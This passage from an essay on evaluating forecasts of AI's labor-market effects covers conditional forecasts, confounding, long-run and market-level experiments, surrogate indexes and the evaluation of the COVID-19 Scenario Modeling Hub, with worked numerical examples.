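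For some outcomes, disagreement within scenarios explains more of the variance in forecasts at long horizons. For labor force participation, its share is 11.6 percent in forecasts for 2030 and 39.7 percent in forecasts for 2050. The economists seem to hold quite different views of how workers and employers will eventually respond to the same technology.

The scenarios leave those responses out on purpose. They describe what AI can do, and participants read in the instructions that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep people from using it. Each participant therefore had to make their own assumptions about adaptation. One economist might forecast 3.3 percent growth under rapid progress because hospitals and law firms adopt AI slowly, and another because they adopt it quickly but many workers leave the labor force. If growth turned out to be 2.5 percent, the forecasts alone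 would not show which assumption was wrong. The question about assisted work hours helps because it makes one assumption about adoption explicit, and similar questions about prices, hiring and retraining would have made more assumptions explicit. Participants also explained their reasoning in writing, and economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, but written explanations are hard to score.

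### Why "if X, then Y" does not mean "X causes Y"

The median economist expects labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow and 55.0 percent if it is rapid. From this 4.2-point gap, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI. They add in a footnote that the gap does not isolate AI's effect, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways. It might have more investment or a different government, for instance.

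Such differences can reverse the apparent effect of a policy. Suppose AI is equally likely to cause severe or mild job losses, and that a retraining program lowers unemployment by one percentage point in either case. The government is much more likely to start the program if the losses are severe.

| Job losses | Chance that the government starts the program | Unemployment with the program | Unemployment without it |
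|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 9% | 10% |
| Mild | 20% | 4% | 5% |

If the program exists, there is an 80 percent chance that job losses are severe, so expected unemployment is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8 percent. If it does not exist, that chance is 20 percent, and expected unemployment is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 percent. A well-informed forecaster would be right to give these two figures. But a minister who took the difference between them as the program's effect would cancel it, even though it lowers unemployment by one point whether or not job losses are severe.

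Karger and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling participants to estimate each policy's effect in isolation, ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. That is the right question for a minister, but nobody can score the answers just by waiting to see whether the policy passes. In the example, unemployment of 9 percent after the program began would look like a failure, even though it would have been 10 percent without the program. Checking a causal forecast requires a credible estimate of what would have happened without the policy, and experiments are the best source of such estimates.

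### Bringing evidence to longer horizons

The simplest way to learn about a long-term effect is to keep a control group for a long time. In the late 1980s, a program called GAIN helped welfare recipients in California find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 randomly chosen people were in the program and 1,040 were in a control group, and researchers followed both groups for nine years. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes the results. The program raised employment by an average of 11.7 percentage points over the first six quarters, but by an average of 6.4 points over all nine years. The paper's figures imply an effect of only about 2 points in the last three years. Projecting the early gain forward would have overestimated the average nine-year effect by more than 80 percent.

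A nine-year trial of an AI system would be much harder to run, because the system would change many times and METR's experience suggests that many people would refuse to go without it. Even if everyone cooperated, the trial would miss effects that reach both groups, such as a lower price for audits.

Randomizing whole markets can reveal some of these wider effects. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this in France in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012). In each of 235 local labor markets, they randomly chose what share of eligible young, educated job seekers to assign to a job-search assistance program (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent), and then randomly chose which individuals to assign. They could then compare job seekers without help who were competing against people who had it with those in markets where nobody did.

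A hypothetical example shows why the second group matters. Suppose 20% of job seekers find a stable job in towns without the program. In towns where half of job seekers get help, 24% of those with help find one, but only 17% of those without it. An ordinary trial within those towns would show a gain of 7 percentage points. Compared with the towns without the program, however, the rate is 4 points higher for people who get help and 3 points lower for the others, so the program raises the overall rate by only half a point.

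The French results followed this pattern. After eight months, people assigned to the program were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those not assigned. But the gains did not last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of job seekers who did not get help, particularly where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the program had very little net benefit. A government could test AI tools similarly, by subsidizing them for a different share of accounting firms in each town. This design would capture competition among firms in the same town. It would miss reactions that cross town borders, such as a fall in the national price of an audit, and would not by itself make the study longer.

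When a decision cannot wait for long-term results, researchers can try to predict them from early ones. A *surrogate* is an early outcome that stands in for a later one, as tumor size does for survival in some cancer trials. Athey and colleagues combine several surrogates into a *surrogate index*, which is the long-term outcome that the early outcomes predict. First, they use older data to estimate how early outcomes relate to the later one. Then they apply that relationship to everyone in a new experiment and compare the average prediction in the two groups. If the relationship is linear, the calculation is short. Suppose a tutoring program raises math scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older data, each point in math goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each point in reading with a rate 0.3 points higher. The predicted effect on graduation is then

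4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points

Athey and colleagues tested the method by setting aside the known long-term results in Riverside and predicting them. They used employment, earnings and welfare receipt as surrogates, and estimated how these relate to long-term employment from data on 13,725 people in three other parts of California. With six quarters of Riverside data, the surrogate index predicted an effect on employment of 6.1 percentage points over nine years; the actual effect was 6.4. With only one quarter, it predicted 1.1.

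The method needs a sound experiment and two assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early outcomes in the index. *Comparability* means that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the older data as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues use online advertising to show how surrogacy can fail. If past ads were informative, people who clicked on them often bought something. A misleading "clickbait" ad gets many clicks from people who have no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks would overestimate sales.

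AI can break surrogacy in the same way. The Turkish students with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice but worse on the exam, though good practice scores normally predict good exam results. Commits used to indicate how much software a developer would release, but AI has raised commits far more than releases. In both cases, people used the tool to produce more of the early outcome without as much of the learning or finished work that used to come with it. Comparability can also fail, for the reason Lucas gave, if employers in 2036 value a skill differently from the employers in the older data. Comparability was relatively easy to achieve in the Riverside test because all the data came from the same program in the same state.

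Without long-term results from the experiment, nobody can test these assumptions. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indexes that have already predicted long-term effects correctly in several studies. Hardly any experiments on AI's effects are old enough to start such a library. Until some are, it is safer to use surrogates close to the final outcome, such as releases that customers keep using, and to treat the prediction as one assumption among others.

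### Scoring projections that depend on behavior

Epidemiologists have already had to score long-range projections that depend on what people do. In December 2020, researchers set up the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, in which several teams projected cases, hospitalizations and deaths 3 to 12 months ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels each of two uncertain factors, such as how many people would get vaccinated and how easily a new variant would spread.

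A scenario projection can miss because the scenario did not happen or because the model was bad. In their *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) assessed the two separately. They found that the actual value fell between the scenarios' two levels for 14 of the 19 factors they could check. They then scored the projections only for weeks and scenarios that had stayed close to reality, which left 31 percent of the material. Scenarios lasted an average of 22 weeks before an unanticipated variant made them obsolete.

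Even then, the teams were overconfident. Their combined 95 percent ranges contained the actual outcome about 79 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for a typical single model. The combined projections still beat a simple rule that nothing would change, with errors 39 to 58 percent smaller on a score that penalizes both misses and wide ranges. Forecasts four weeks ahead did better, but they could use more recent data. The projections were weakest when hospitals most needed them, correctly identifying only 24 percent of the periods in which numbers rose.

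The scenarios were roughly right about how easily the Delta variant would spread, but the projections still missed the size and timing of its 2021 wave. Howerton and colleagues think that people's response to the lull in early summer was one of several causes, along with the rapid fading of vaccine protection. The projections did much better for the first Omicron wave, when behavior was fairly stable. In three rounds, the scenarios included assumptions about measures such as masks and distancing, but there was too little data to check whether those assumptions came true.

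Forecasters of AI's effects could avoid that last problem by choosing assumptions about behavior that someone already collects data on. They could score the programmer forecast for 2029 separately on whether software got cheaper, whether fewer students chose computing, and whether the number of jobs fell as expected. A correct figure for jobs would deserve less credit if both assumptions had been wrong. Similar cases occurred in the hub, where the scenario closest to reality did not produce the best projections for 43 percent of the combinations of round and outcome that Howerton and colleagues examined.

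Choosing the relevant scenarios afterwards can also make projections look more accurate than they were, because ordinary forecasters can't submit four answers and be scored only on the one or two closest to the outcome. A fair evaluation needs rules, set in advance, for deciding which scenario has happened.

### Can a forecast with conditions be wrong?

A forecaster who attaches enough conditions to a forecast will almost never have to face a score. Suppose someone predicts that programming jobs will fall by 30 percent if models keep improving, no new law restricts them, customers don't order more software and the economy avoids a recession. If each condition has an even chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is

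0.5⁴ = 0.0625

or about 6 percent. To get 20 scored forecasts of this kind, the forecaster would have to publish about 320. Vague conditions make things worse, because after a miss the forecaster can always argue that models did not really "keep improving".

One remedy is to treat most expectations about behavior as assumptions instead of conditions. A forecast is void if a condition fails, but it still counts if an assumption fails, and the failed assumption helps explain any miss. The reactions in the programmer table are assumptions, so all three rows will be scored whatever customers and students do.

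A few conditions are still worth including, since state officials planning computing courses may want to know what to expect if AI improves quickly. But a forecast that depends on one condition with even odds can be scored only half the time, and one that depends on two such conditions only a quarter of the time. It is better to give a forecast for every possibility, as Karger and colleagues did with their three scenarios, because one of the forecasts should then always be scorable. This becomes impractical with more conditions, since four yes-or-no conditions make 16 combinations.

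Karger and colleagues also asked for an unconditional forecast, which gets a score in any case and limits what a forecaster can say in the others. A person's average forecast across the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, should equal that person's unconditional one. The economists' medians for growth pass this test, even though medians do not have to:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5 percent

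An economist who wanted to forecast 10 percent growth under rapid progress would have to raise the unconditional forecast to about 3.4 percent, which would be less accurate if growth stayed at 2.5 percent. But this constraint is weak for unlikely scenarios. If rapid progress had a 1 percent probability, the same 10 percent forecast would change the unconditional forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

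The best compromise is usually to give an unconditional forecast and then show how it depends on one well-chosen condition. The programmer forecast gives a 10 percent chance that jobs will have fallen by at least 30 percent in 2029. The forecaster could add a 40 percent chance that spending on custom software will be at least a fifth higher in 2029 than in 2026, and put the chance of such a fall in jobs at 4 percent if spending rises that much and 14 percent if it doesn't. These figures are consistent, since 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 14 = 10. Once the 2029 figures are out, the forecaster will get separate scores for the 10 percent, the 40 percent, and whichever of the 4 or 14 percent applies.
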